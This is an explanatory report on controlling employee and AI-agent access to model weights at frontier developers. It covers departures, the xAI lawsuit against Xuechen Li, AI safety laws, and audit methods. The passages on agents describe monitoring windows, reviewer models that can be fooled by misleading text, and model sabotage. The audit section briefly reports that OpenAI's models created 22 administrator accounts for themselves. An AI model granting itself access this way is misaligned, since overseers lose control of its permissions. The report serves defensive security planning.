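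An imperfect tool could still save reviewers a great deal of time. Baumer and colleagues' specialists estimated that 22.8 percent of entitlements were excessive. At that rate, the hypothetical developer with 80,000 entitlements would have 18,240 excessive ones. If a model flagged 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, managers would have 19,504 entitlements to review instead of 80,000, and about 84 percent of them would be excessive. The model's accuracy figures are invented, but managers have much more reason to read a list that consists mostly of real problems.

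The tool itself needs limits because an intruder would want its map of everyone's excess access. Brockman advises companies to start with read-only access to a single repository or to existing logs, with a person making every decision. In its own effort, OpenAI expanded the amount of work its agents could do separately from their authority to make changes. An agent that can propose removing a permission but can't edit the permission system would provide most of the benefit without being able to grant itself access.

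### Whether rules for people suit agents

Least privilege is at least as sensible for agents as for people, but the procedures for applying it are designed for a few thousand employees who stay for years and work at human speed.

Reviewing the templates from which a company creates agents is more practical than reviewing each agent. If 1,000 employees each start 20 agents a day, the company creates 20,000 identities a day, and nearly all of them will have expired before the next quarterly review. Checking forty templates, such as "fix a bug in one repository," would take a few hours, though a mistake in one would affect thousands of agents.

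Time limits on access protect less when the holder works fast. During a two-hour grant, a person might open 60 files, while an agent that opens one per second could open 7,200. Limits on the number of files or the amount of data suit agents better. For example, a grant could end after 200 files or two hours, whichever comes first.

The same speed makes it harder for monitoring to stop an agent in time. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. Staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. An agent taking one action per second could take 3,600 in that hour, so the 35 seconds Control Room needs matters little by comparison. Permissions have to limit the damage until the work is paused. Monitoring also uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as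 the models it monitors.

Human approval is the hardest procedure to maintain. If each of those 20 daily agents asked for permission five times, every employee would face 100 requests a day and would soon approve them without reading them. For Codex, OpenAI offers a mode in which another model reviews any action that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments this would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July test runs it tried. But OpenAI ran those experiments on a known incident, and a new one would be harder to recognize. The same misleading text may also fool both models if they are similar.

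Some controls designed for employees do not work on AI agents. An agent has no criminal record to check, and the threat of dismissal gives it no obvious reason to behave. The SL5 Standard's interviews and disclosure forms do not protect against a model that sabotages research. The nearest substitute for screening is testing the model before giving it access. Deterrence has to apply to the employee who starts the agent, which is fair only if she can see what the agent is allowed to open and can stop it.

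## Removing access when people change jobs or leave

Besides having a login, an employee who changes teams or resigns may own service accounts, have agents running in her name, know shared passwords and keep company files on her own devices. Her employer has to deal with all of these, sometimes before the people who run the systems have heard that she is leaving.

### The rules for transfers and departures

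NIST covers departures in control PS-4 and transfers in PS-5, both of which appear in FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)*. When someone's employment ends, an organization that follows PS-4 has to:

- disable her access to systems within a period the organization sets;
- revoke her passwords, keys and other credentials;
- hold an exit interview that covers information security;
- recover security-related property;
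- keep its own access to the information and systems she controlled.

The last item is a reason not to delete an account on its owner's final day. The account may hold the only copy of some experiment results, or evidence that its owner took something.

NIST and FedRAMP let each company set its own deadline for disabling access, so a company can meet PS-4 by cutting access within 15 minutes or within 15 days. PS-5 is just as flexible about transfers. The company must check whether a transferred employee still needs her current access to systems and buildings, change it to match her new job, and notify whoever it has decided should know.

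Since NIST leaves the timing open, the third column below is a suggestion for an AI developer.

| Event | What starts the process | When access should end | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | The start date in the new team | Old role: after a short overlap | Nobody removes the old role |
| Resignation | The employee's notice | Weights: at once. The rest: by the last day | She copied files before giving notice |
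| Dismissal | The company's decision | As she is told, or just before | Someone overlooks one of her accounts |
| End of a contract | The date in the contract | Automatically on that date | The contractor leaves early and nobody tells the developer |

A dismissed employee may have a grievance and still be able to log in. NIST's notes on PS-4, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, mention that organizations sometimes consider disabling the account before telling the person. Managers and administrators then have to agree on the exact time, because an employee who is locked out an hour early will learn of the dismissal that way.

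Under NIST's control PS-7, an organization requires its outside providers to report when any of their staff who hold the organization's credentials or badges transfer or leave. Without such a rule, a contractor who quits the provider in March could keep a working account until the contract ends in December.

In a large organization, some people who need to know about a departure hear late or not at all, according to the NIST text in grokify's *PS*. NIST's remedy is to automate the alerts or the disabling of accounts, though it expects this only for high-impact systems. A developer could link its personnel records to its login system, so that an end date in the records closes the employee's account. This would still miss contractors and outside evaluators who aren't in those records.

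### Why transfers leave people with too much access

People who resign eventually return their laptops, which prompts somebody to close their accounts. An employee who transfers keeps the same login and laptop, so nothing prompts anyone to remove her old permissions, and they cause no trouble that anyone would notice.

It can also be unclear who should review a transferred employee's access. Tarleton State University's *PS-5* assigns the review to the system's owner, the employee's former manager "and/or" the new manager, so each can reasonably assume that another has done it. The former manager has little reason to spend time on someone who has left the team, the new manager won't recognize the old team's storage buckets, and the system's owner may not know that the employee has moved.

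Suppose an employee starts with 80 entitlements, 45 specific to her team, and each new team requires another 45. If nobody removes anything, she has 215 entitlements (80 + 3 × 45) after three transfers but needs only 80. An access review is unlikely to fix this. If her reviewer revoked 1.2 percent of the entitlements he reviewed, the rate Groll and colleagues found at one organization, he would remove two or three of the 135 she no longer needs.

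The combination of permissions an employee accumulates can matter more than the number. An infrastructure engineer who moves to the security team may be able to delete logs while still administering the permission system, which breaks the separation of duties even though each permission was correct when granted.

Old roles should end by default. When the company assigns an employee a new role, the system puts an expiry date on the old one, perhaps 14 days later, and her former manager can renew particular entitlements if the handover takes longer. If everyone forgets about the transfer, she loses access and complains. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this kind of mistake to one that leaves access in place. One-off exceptions need the same expiry date because they aren't part of the role and wouldn't end with it.

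Any nightly job that runs under her old permissions will fail on day 15, so the company has to list the programs and agents she owns and give each a new owner before the old role expires.

Removing an employee's old access when she changes jobs doesn't remove what she has learned. At RAND's strictest level for protecting algorithmic insights, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Someone who moves from one to another knows the secrets of both, even if her permissions are up to date. A developer that applies the rule strictly would have to restrict such moves, which would probably frustrate the people it most wants to keep.

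### A resignation, step by step

Suppose a researcher who works with model weights gives two weeks' notice on a Monday morning. A careful developer might proceed as follows.

1. **Notice.** Her manager records the resignation the same morning, which alerts the security team. If he waits until Thursday, every later step starts three days late.
2. **Weight access.** Within the hour, the company cancels any open grant and removes her from the lists of people who can request or approve access. A colleague takes over any work that requires the weights.
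3. **Recent downloads.** By Wednesday, an analyst has checked the past 60 days of logs for unusual downloads and for transfers to personal accounts or disks.
4. **Exit interview.** In her second week, someone asks which keys, scheduled programs and copies of files she has. She also gets a reminder of the confidentiality duties that continue after she leaves, and an optional NIST enhancement has her sign an acknowledgment of them. Holding the interview before her last day leaves time to act on her answers.
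5. **Sign-on.** At the end of her last day, the company disables her account so that she can't log in again.
6. **Live sessions.** Administrators then close every session that is still open, because disabling an account may block new logins without ending existing ones.
7. **Shared secrets.** The owners of any password or key she could read replace it.
8. **Devices.** She returns her laptop, badge and security keys. The company keeps the laptop unerased for a few weeks in case it has to investigate.
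9. **Confirmation.** Someone who didn't do the work checks that none of her credentials still function, and records the time.

Replacing shared secrets is the step a busy company is most likely to skip when an employee leaves. If the employee could read 40 secrets, and each takes half an hour to replace without breaking the programs that use it, the departure creates 20 hours of work. With 150 such departures a year, the work would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's time. The company would be better off with a system that delivers secrets directly to approved programs, so that few employees ever see one.

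### How close to departure people take data

The usual evidence on when departing employees steal information comes from CERT, a security program at Carnegie Mellon University, and is more than a decade old. *A Pattern for Increased Monitoring for Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, Hanley and Mundie, 2012) drew on 48 cases of theft from a database of insiders prosecuted in US courts. Well over half of the thieves had taken at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving. Moore, Hanley and Mundie recommended that companies closely review the last 30 days of activity by anyone leaving a job with access to valuable information.

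In a follow-up, *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) examined how far back such a review should go. They started with 93 cases, but only 26 had the right sequence of events and reliable dates. For each of the 26, they counted the days between the last known theft and the end of employment. They then fitted a curve to these counts and used it to generate 1,000 simulated data sets. About 70 percent of last thefts fell within 60 days of departure, and slightly more than 30 percent within three weeks.

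The curve is a geometric distribution, in which the chance of a last theft shrinks by the same proportion with each day further back. With their estimate of 0.02049 for the daily rate, the share of last thefts in the final *d* days is roughly:

1 − (1 − 0.02049)^d

This gives about 25 percent for the final 14 days, 46 percent for 30 days, 71 percent for 60 days and 93 percent for 130 days. Extending the review from 60 to 130 days more than doubles the work and adds 22 percentage points.

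These percentages are rough because the curve fits the data poorly. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.017, meaning that data this far from the curve would be unusual if the curve were right. Moore and colleagues used the curve anyway because they had so few cases, and argued that it errs toward a longer review. The sample also leaves out thieves who were never caught or prosecuted, and anyone whose employer discovered the theft before they left. A 60-day review would have missed Linwei Ding's main uploads from Google, which ended about eight months before he resigned.

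### Cutting everything at notice

Some employers end all access as soon as someone resigns. This is simple to do, and it prevents employees from using their access to steal during the notice period, when they have little to lose by breaking the rules.

Cutting off access when employees give notice would stop fewer thefts than it seems to. With two weeks' notice, the curve implies that about three quarters of thieves finish stealing before they tell anyone they are leaving. Employees would also learn that giving notice ends their access, so dishonest ones would copy what they wanted first, and honest ones might delay telling their managers that they were leaving.

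The loss of work is easier to measure. If 150 people resign in a year and each would have spent two weeks handing over projects, the company loses 300 weeks of work, or about six working years. They would have spent much of that time explaining things nobody had written down.

A developer can get most of the security benefit by immediately ending only some of a departing employee's access. She should always lose access to the weights immediately, since handing over a project seldom requires reading them and a colleague can run the jobs while she watches. She should also immediately lose administrator rights, the ability to download in bulk, and access to restricted projects she isn't handing over. She can keep her email, her calendar and her own project's documents until her last day, preferably on a company laptop that blocks uploads to personal accounts.

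Dismissals are different because there is usually nothing to hand over. Resignations are also different when the first check of the logs finds something alarming. A company can also use garden leave, keeping an employee on the payroll without work, when she knows a great deal and is joining a direct competitor. Garden leave doesn't recover anything she has already copied. According to OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), xAI alleged that its former engineer Jimmy Fraiture had xAI code on a personal device and deleted it while on garden leave, before he started at OpenAI.

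### Working out when access really ends

Disabling a sign-on account is often the step that managers think of as removing access. But the employee may hold credentials that the login system issued earlier, and other systems will accept them until they expire or someone revokes them. To find when access really ends, the company takes each credential and asks which comes first, revocation or expiry. The slowest credential determines the answer:

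time until access ends = the largest value of min(revocation delay, remaining lifetime)

In the following example, time is measured from when the company disables an employee's sign-on. She has just obtained a one-hour token, which lets a program use an internal service, and a 12-hour certificate for logging in to servers. She also has a key she created two years ago for a storage bucket and forgot about.

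| Credential | Time until someone revokes it | Remaining lifetime | Access ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Nobody revokes it | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Certificate | 3 hours | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| Forgotten key | 90 days, at the next review | Unlimited | 90 days |

Her access ends after 90 days, or continues indefinitely if the review also misses the key. The company's records will probably show that it ended on her last afternoon at work.

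Speeding up the other steps makes no difference while the key exists. If administrators could revoke certificates in five minutes instead of three hours, removing all her access would still take 90 days. A rule that every key expires after 30 days would reduce that to 30. If the company kept a register of keys and their owners, and revoked hers within the hour, removing all her access would take three hours, the time needed to revoke the certificate.

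Late notice from the personnel department is a bigger problem than the table suggests, because an employee who has left can keep obtaining new tokens and certificates until the company disables her sign-on. Their short lifetimes don't limit her access during that time. If the notice arrives two days late, she could have a working certificate for 48 + 3 = 51 hours after she should have lost access.

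The calculation misses any access that isn't on the list of credentials. A session opened with a certificate may stay open after the certificate expires, so it needs its own row in the table. A program that still runs on the employee's behalf also needs a row, as does a link between her chatbot account and the code repository like the ones Hacktron used at OpenAI. Files she has already copied don't belong in the table, because revoking access doesn't affect them.

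### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Little is public about how frontier developers handle departures, but xAI described its exit paperwork when it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025.

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) presents one side of the dispute. Li joined in February 2024 as one of the company's first 20 or so engineers and helped to develop and train its Grok models. His access covered components across all of xAI's technology. In June and July 2025, he sold about $7 million of his shares in two sales. On July 25, the day he received the last of the money, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. xAI says he renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs.

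Li resigned on July 28, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On August 1, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had searched for xAI's documents and returned them all. xAI says it relied on the certificate and let him leave without investigating further. It found the transfer on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software that detects data leaving the company. That was 17 days after the alleged copying and 10 days after he left.

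If these dates are right, cutting off his access when he gave notice would have been three days too late. Reviewing his recent activity then would have had a good chance of finding the transfer while he was still an employee, since the logs that later exposed it should already have existed. Deleting logs on his laptop didn't hide the transfer, presumably because the security software kept its records somewhere he couldn't reach. The certificate gave xAI a clearer legal claim, but his signature wasn't evidence of honesty, since a thief would have signed it too.

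Narrower access might have reduced what he could take. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of the company's "entire code base." In a company of 20 engineers, it may have made sense for each to work on everything, but nothing in xAI's account suggests that the company narrowed his access as it grew.

#### Li's response and the court order

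xAI says that Li, with his lawyer present, admitted taking the files and hiding his tracks, both in meetings and in a handwritten statement. He then agreed to let investigators examine his accounts and devices. According to xAI, he left out the password to the most important account, which he had changed on August 11 after receiving its demand letter, and his lawyer later said that he couldn't remember it.

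At a hearing on September 2, Li's lawyer conceded that Judge Rita Lin would issue a temporary restraining order, but objected that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case. The judge granted the order that day. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to surrender his devices and online storage for up to 14 days of examination. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its confidential information. The judge gave him a day to identify any parts he refused to obey on Fifth Amendment grounds. Such an order preserves the situation while a case proceeds and doesn't decide whether the accusations are true.

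The case against Li appears to have no reported final judgment. OpenAI withdrew his job offer after the order, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that specializes in such disputes.

xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. OpenAI argued that Li had never worked there and that xAI hadn't even alleged that he transferred its code to OpenAI. Judge Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. On June 15, she dismissed it for good, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything or that he disclosed secrets in a presentation during his recruitment (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*). She reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI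 Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. Neither dismissal settles what Li did.

A lawsuit is a poor substitute for finding stolen files before an employee leaves. Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI's early court order against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. The order kept him from starting work there, so xAI had no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used anything he took. California courts also refuse to assume that someone who moves to a similar job will inevitably use their old employer's secrets. Even with access to the rival's source code, it could be very hard to prove that a stolen file influenced a finished model.

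### Monitoring people who are leaving

Reviewing the logs of everyone who resigns treats them all as possible thieves, though most haven't stolen anything. Suppose two of 150 leavers in a year took data, and a review catches 70 percent of thieves but also flags 5 percent of innocent people. On average, it will flag 1.4 thieves and 7.4 innocent employees, so about five in six of the people flagged will have done nothing wrong. These rates are invented, but thieves will be rare at any normal company, so the company should ask flagged employees for an explanation before accusing them. For example, an engineer who downloaded 40 gigabytes in her last month may have been preparing the handover.

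In 2012, Moore and colleagues advised companies to make consent to monitoring a condition of employment, respect employees' legal rights to privacy, and treat all leavers consistently. A fixed review period helps keep treatment consistent. If the company checks 60 days of work account activity for everyone with the same access, a manager can't use the review to search years of messages from someone he dislikes.

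Their sample alert was also narrow. It covered email that a departing employee had sent outside the company in the past 30 days, and notified an analyst only if the total size in a day exceeded a threshold. The rule reveals little about the employee's private life, but it would miss an upload to personal cloud storage, which xAI says was Li's method. A developer could extend the alert to such uploads by recording their size and destination without reading their contents.

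Personal devices call for more restraint, because they hold medical records, family photographs and messages to lawyers. The order against Li covered only devices and accounts he had created or used since joining xAI. It let him buy new devices in the meantime and withhold communications with his lawyers. He had allegedly admitted to theft by then, so an employer would need a very good reason to demand more from someone who is only resigning.

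### Exit paperwork and whistleblowers

An employee may have a lawful reason to keep a document. Suppose a safety researcher believes that her company misled a regulator about a dangerous model, and she has saved a test report that supports her claim. If she signed a certificate worded like xAI's, she would be declaring that she had returned every company document. Unless the certificate makes an exception for lawful reporting, she has to give up her evidence, sign a false statement, or draw attention to herself by refusing to sign.

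Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, she isn't liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of its confidentiality agreements can't collect extra damages or legal fees from her under the Act. The immunity covers disclosure, but it is less clear how far it protects someone who first takes a large number of files home. Giving the relevant document to a lawyer or regulator before leaving is safer for her than keeping a private archive, and it exposes fewer of the company's secrets.

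In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign exit agreements that included a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former employees from it. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting concerns to regulators.

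The ban on criticism did little to protect OpenAI's technology, since a separate duty of confidentiality already covered its secrets. The ban mainly deterred people from speaking about safety or management, which they could do without revealing secrets.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, now bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, and from punishing those who do. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices the same problem may have to rely on older, more general whistleblower laws. Developers could close that gap by including an exception for such reports in everyone's exit paperwork. They could also preserve the logs and files of any leaver who has raised a concern, so that she doesn't have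 to take copies to protect the evidence.

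## Proving that the controls work: legal duties, audits and tests

Several recent laws and codes, including California's frontier AI law, mention employees' access to model weights. Most let the developer decide how strict the controls are, so outsiders have to rely on audits, tests and published figures to judge whether the controls work.

### What the laws and codes require

California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties," which includes employees (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law sets no minimum standard for that protection, but it requires the company to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of such a company's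 annual revenue, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

This gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that promises to review access to its weights every 30 days breaks the law if it misses a deadline. OpenAI says its controls on interfaces to the weights are "subject to regular review," which would be very hard to violate. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about following the framework, but this doesn't prevent vagueness, because a vague statement can still be true.

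A theft of weights is a reportable incident in itself only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an employee sold a copy and nobody had yet been killed or injured, the developer might not have to tell the state.

New York and Illinois have followed California. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three laws use the same core template, so New York's amended RAISE Act probably treats weights in much the same way. Before Illinois acted, another law firm, Akerman, observed that neither California nor New York had a clear way to check that developers follow their own frameworks.

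On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with relying on developers' own documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a version from before final passage, so the enacted wording may differ. In that version, audits begin on January 1, 2028, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

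The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. If the framework promises only regular reviews of access, an auditor who finds regular reviews has to record compliance, even if 400 people can open the model weights. She can criticize that number in her assessment of internal controls.

#### The European code

The European Union's rules are more specific. The AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to protect them adequately against cyberattacks, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) offers a voluntary way to comply. For unreleased weights, its appendix calls for:

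- a registry of every device and location that stores them;
- explicit authorization of each person and program with access, checked at least every six months;
- a limit on how many people can reach them without a hardened interface;
- background checks on employees and contractors who have access or might reasonably get it, including access to the systems that manage permissions.

The last item covers the administrators whom a list of weight users would miss.

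A company that signs the code can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective. According to the copy of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must also state which attackers it defends against, and these must include insiders. It is unclear whether a company could exclude its most trusted staff from that list, as Anthropic did in 2025.

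Signatories are expected to get an independent outside review of their security only "if internal expertise is inadequate," and a company may decide that its own expertise is adequate. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if no one has been hurt.

#### Binding and voluntary rules

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor appointed under it could examine employees' access to model weights, but it is unclear whether the accord requires this.

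| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | The European AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | The AI Office, using signatories' reports |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | The attorney general can sue; no required audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | No clear mechanism yet, according to Akerman |
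| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in January 2028 | An independent auditor, every year |
| White House accord | Voluntary and legally unenforceable | An external auditor, on terms that are unclear |

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits test

Until the Illinois audits begin, the main outside checks that developers cite are audits against two general security standards. OpenAI lists SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification among the ways it validates its controls, and Anthropic had passed both by May 2025.

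A SOC 2 audit compares a company's controls with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For access controls, the auditor checks whether the company authorizes people before giving them credentials, follows least privilege and removes access they no longer need. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The auditor typically samples new and former employees, checking for an approval for each new employee and a removal date for each former one.

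An ISO 27001 certificate covers a company's system for managing security. The auditor checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls to match and reviews the results. An annex to the standard lists controls to consider, including some for access rights and administrators' privileges. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller audit each year.

Neither result shows that the weights are safe from an employee who is allowed to open them. The audits mainly test whether access followed the company's procedure. If that employee copies the weights during an approved two-hour grant, the auditor will still find the request, approval and expiry in order.

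The company also decides which systems the audit covers and writes the controls that the auditor tests. It would pass a control such as "a manager approves access to model storage" whether managers had approved 12 people or 400.

Sampling can miss rare failures. If 1 percent of grants lacked proper approval, a random sample of 25 would have about a 78 percent chance (0.99²⁵) of including none of them. An auditor who samples from approval tickets cannot find access that never had a ticket. The 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI's models created for themselves in 2026 would presumably not have appeared in such a sample.

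A SOC 2 report doesn't guarantee that nobody can get into a company's systems. Cathedral Systems got into some of Anthropic's business systems in October 2026 despite Anthropic's certificates. The auditors didn't necessarily make a mistake, since the vendors' software may have been outside the audit's scope.

The certificates are still worth having, because a developer without one may have no reliable process for removing the access of employees who leave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* recommends drawing on both standards, and says independent audits can expose gaps even where no rule requires an audit. Anthropic says outside auditors who examined its early design for ASL-3 suggested important improvements, but it hasn't published their suggestions.

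### How an assessor could test one weight store

An assessor learns more by tracing all access to one set of model weights than by sampling access across the whole company. The method below starts from the weight files, so it can find access that never went through the official process.

The assessor picks one place that stores model weights, preferably those of the newest unreleased model. She should make the choice herself, after comparing the company's registry of copies of the weights with the results of a search for very large files.

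To list every identity that can read it, she starts with the people and service accounts that have direct permission. She then adds everyone who could give themselves that permission or change a program that has it, and repeats this until no new names appear. She also needs to check backups, encryption keys, emergency accounts, AI agents and the cloud provider's staff.

Suppose the company has approved 20 people for access. The permission system shows those 20 and four service accounts. Six administrators can add anyone to the approved group, and three managers can appoint administrators. Thirty engineers can change the programs that run under the service accounts, and five of them are among the approved 20. In total, 20 + 6 + 3 + 25 = 54 people have access or could arrange it.

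Most of them can't act alone. The 20 need a colleague's approval to open the weights, and the engineers need the same approval to change the code. If the company requires no second approval for changes to the group itself, the only people who can reach the weights alone are the six administrators and three managers, none of whom is on the approved list.

The assessor compares the result with the approved list and finds 34 people and possibly several service accounts that the list omits. For each, the company has to remove the access route, require a second person or add the name to the list. Listed names with no working access suggest that nobody maintains the list.

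**Sampling grants and departures.** The assessor samples the storage logs for occasions when somebody opened the weights and looks for an approval for each. If she started from the approvals, she would find only approved access. For departures, she starts from payroll and contractor records and checks when each leaver's last credential stopped working. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* treats least privilege and termination procedures as separate practices, and she should report them separately because a company can be good at one and bad at the other.

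A sample with no failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If 5 percent of departures had been mishandled, a sample of 60 would still have about a 5 percent chance of containing no failures (0.95⁶⁰). Ruling out a 1 percent failure rate with the same confidence takes about 300 cases. At a developer with 360 requests for access to model weights a month and 150 resignations a year, an auditor might as well have software check every case.

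To simulate an insider, a test team gets an ordinary employee's account and laptop and tries to send a decoy out of the company. The decoy has the size, format and label of real weights but contains nothing useful, so the test can't leak the real ones. The team should then try again with a researcher's approved access, with two cooperating employees, and with the credentials of someone recorded as having left the company.

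The most useful test result is how much data got out before somebody stopped the transfer. Suppose the company limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second and its analysts cut the connection after six hours. By then, 27 gigabytes have left, which is under 3 percent of a one-terabyte model but 43 percent of the 62.5-gigabyte reduced copy that a thief might settle for.

The European code also calls for periodic "personnel integrity testing," though its appendix gives no method. A company could test approvers with little effort by sending them a few access requests with implausible reasons. Offering employees fake bribes would probably damage trust more than the results could justify. The company should use the results of any test to fix the procedure before it considers punishing anyone.

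If the test team fails to get past the controls, this shows only that its methods didn't work in the time it had. A real insider may have years, and knows which colleagues approve every request.

| Step | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the store | Registry of copies; search for large files | The search finds a copy that the registry lacks |
| List identities | Live exports from the permission, key and code systems | A spreadsheet made for the visit, with no service accounts |
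| Compare lists | An approved list that predates the assessment | Dozens of removals in the week before |
| Sample grants and departures | Storage logs; payroll and contractor records | Approvals within seconds; an account in use after its owner left |
| Act as an insider | The test team's log beside the defenders' log | The company forbids the use of trusted accounts, or warns the analysts |

### Four measures, and how companies can game them

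An assessment describes one store at one time, so a company also needs a few metrics it can calculate every month to see whether access is getting tighter. The four below are useful, but a manager under pressure can improve any of them without making the weights safer.

The first is the **number of people who can reach the weights** by any route. In the example above, a company that counted only direct permissions would report 20 instead of 54. It could also lower the count by moving people's work to a shared service account or by leaving out compressed copies of the model. The count is harder to understate if the company reports how many people can act alone and how many need one accomplice, and the assessor has checked the routes.

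The **share of access that is standing** depends heavily on whether a company counts people or hours. Suppose 60 people work with the weights. Three have standing access, and the other 57 each get six two-hour grants a month. By headcount, 5 percent of access is standing. In a 30-day month, though, the three have 2,160 hours of access in total and the 57 have 684, so by hours the share is 76 percent. A company can also relabel standing access as temporary by issuing 30-day grants that renew automatically. It should report hours, along with the length of its longest grant including renewals.

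For the **age of exceptions**, the number older than 90 days is a better measure than the average age, which is easy to manipulate. Ten exceptions that are each a year old have an average age of 365 days. If the company grants 90 more, the average falls to about 38 days the next day, although all ten old exceptions are still there. Counting from the date each exception was first granted prevents anyone from resetting its age by closing and reopening it.

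The **time to full removal** runs until a leaver's last working credential is disabled. Companies can make this figure look better than it is by starting the clock when the ticket arrives, stopping it when the sign-on account closes, or leaving out contractors. A median also hides the slowest removals, which matter most. If 95 of 100 leavers lose all access within an hour and five keep a working key for 90 days, the median is under an hour. The company should report the slowest case and the share that took more than a day.

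When a company games one measure, the effect sometimes shows up in another. For example, if it removes 40 researchers from the approved list and then gives them exceptions, the number of exceptions rises. Readers should therefore look at all four measures together.

### What developers have published

No frontier developer appears to have published any of the four. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in "security and security-adjacent roles" and that it had introduced more than 100 new controls. The first figure is barely within the 5 to 10 percent the company expected, and it depends on what counts as adjacent. Neither figure measures how many people can open the weights. Anthropic also said it was improving its metrics for resolving exceptions on time, so it presumably tracks something like their age internally.

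OpenAI's framework gives no figures on access to model weights. Its 35-second figure for Control Room measures how quickly AI agents can be stopped, not how many employees could take a copy of the weights.

Outsiders could compare the first measure with RAND's limit of 20 people able to make full copies, so publishing a figure such as 15 or 300 would show critics whether a developer meets that limit. That may be one reason no developer has published one.

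### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Developers have a better reason to stay silent, since details about access can help a thief. An intelligence service could use the list of 54 names from the hypothetical assessment to choose whom to recruit. If a developer disclosed that old keys keep working for 90 days, attackers would know to target employees who left recently.

The objection that disclosure helps attackers is much weaker for totals. An attacker who learns that 54 people can reach the weights still doesn't know which 54, and could probably already identify many of the likely ones from their job titles and published papers. A low number may discourage some attackers. Exact figures for a known weakness are riskier, so a company could delay publishing them until it has fixed the problem. It could also publish the number of people with access as a range, such as "25 to 50."

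A confidential audit avoids most of the conflict for everything more sensitive. Under the Illinois bill, the auditor sees unredacted material, but the developer can require the auditor to read it on the developer's premises without copying it or taking notes. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why.

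When an audit is confidential, the public has to trust the auditor. The developer chooses and pays her, and she may want the contract again next year. The ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove that incentive. She also becomes an insider who knows every route to the weights, which is a good reason to have auditors read documents on the developer's premises and to keep the audit team small.

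Regulators could check the auditor's work, but some would see more than others. Under the European code, the AI Office receives developers' reports unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Those reports must describe all of the company's security measures for the model. Under the Illinois bill, developers send the state a redacted copy of the audit and may also redact the version that officials see on request. An official in Illinois could therefore know that a company had passed without knowing how many people could access its weights. The legislature could fix this by requiring auditors to give the state the four measures in confidence.
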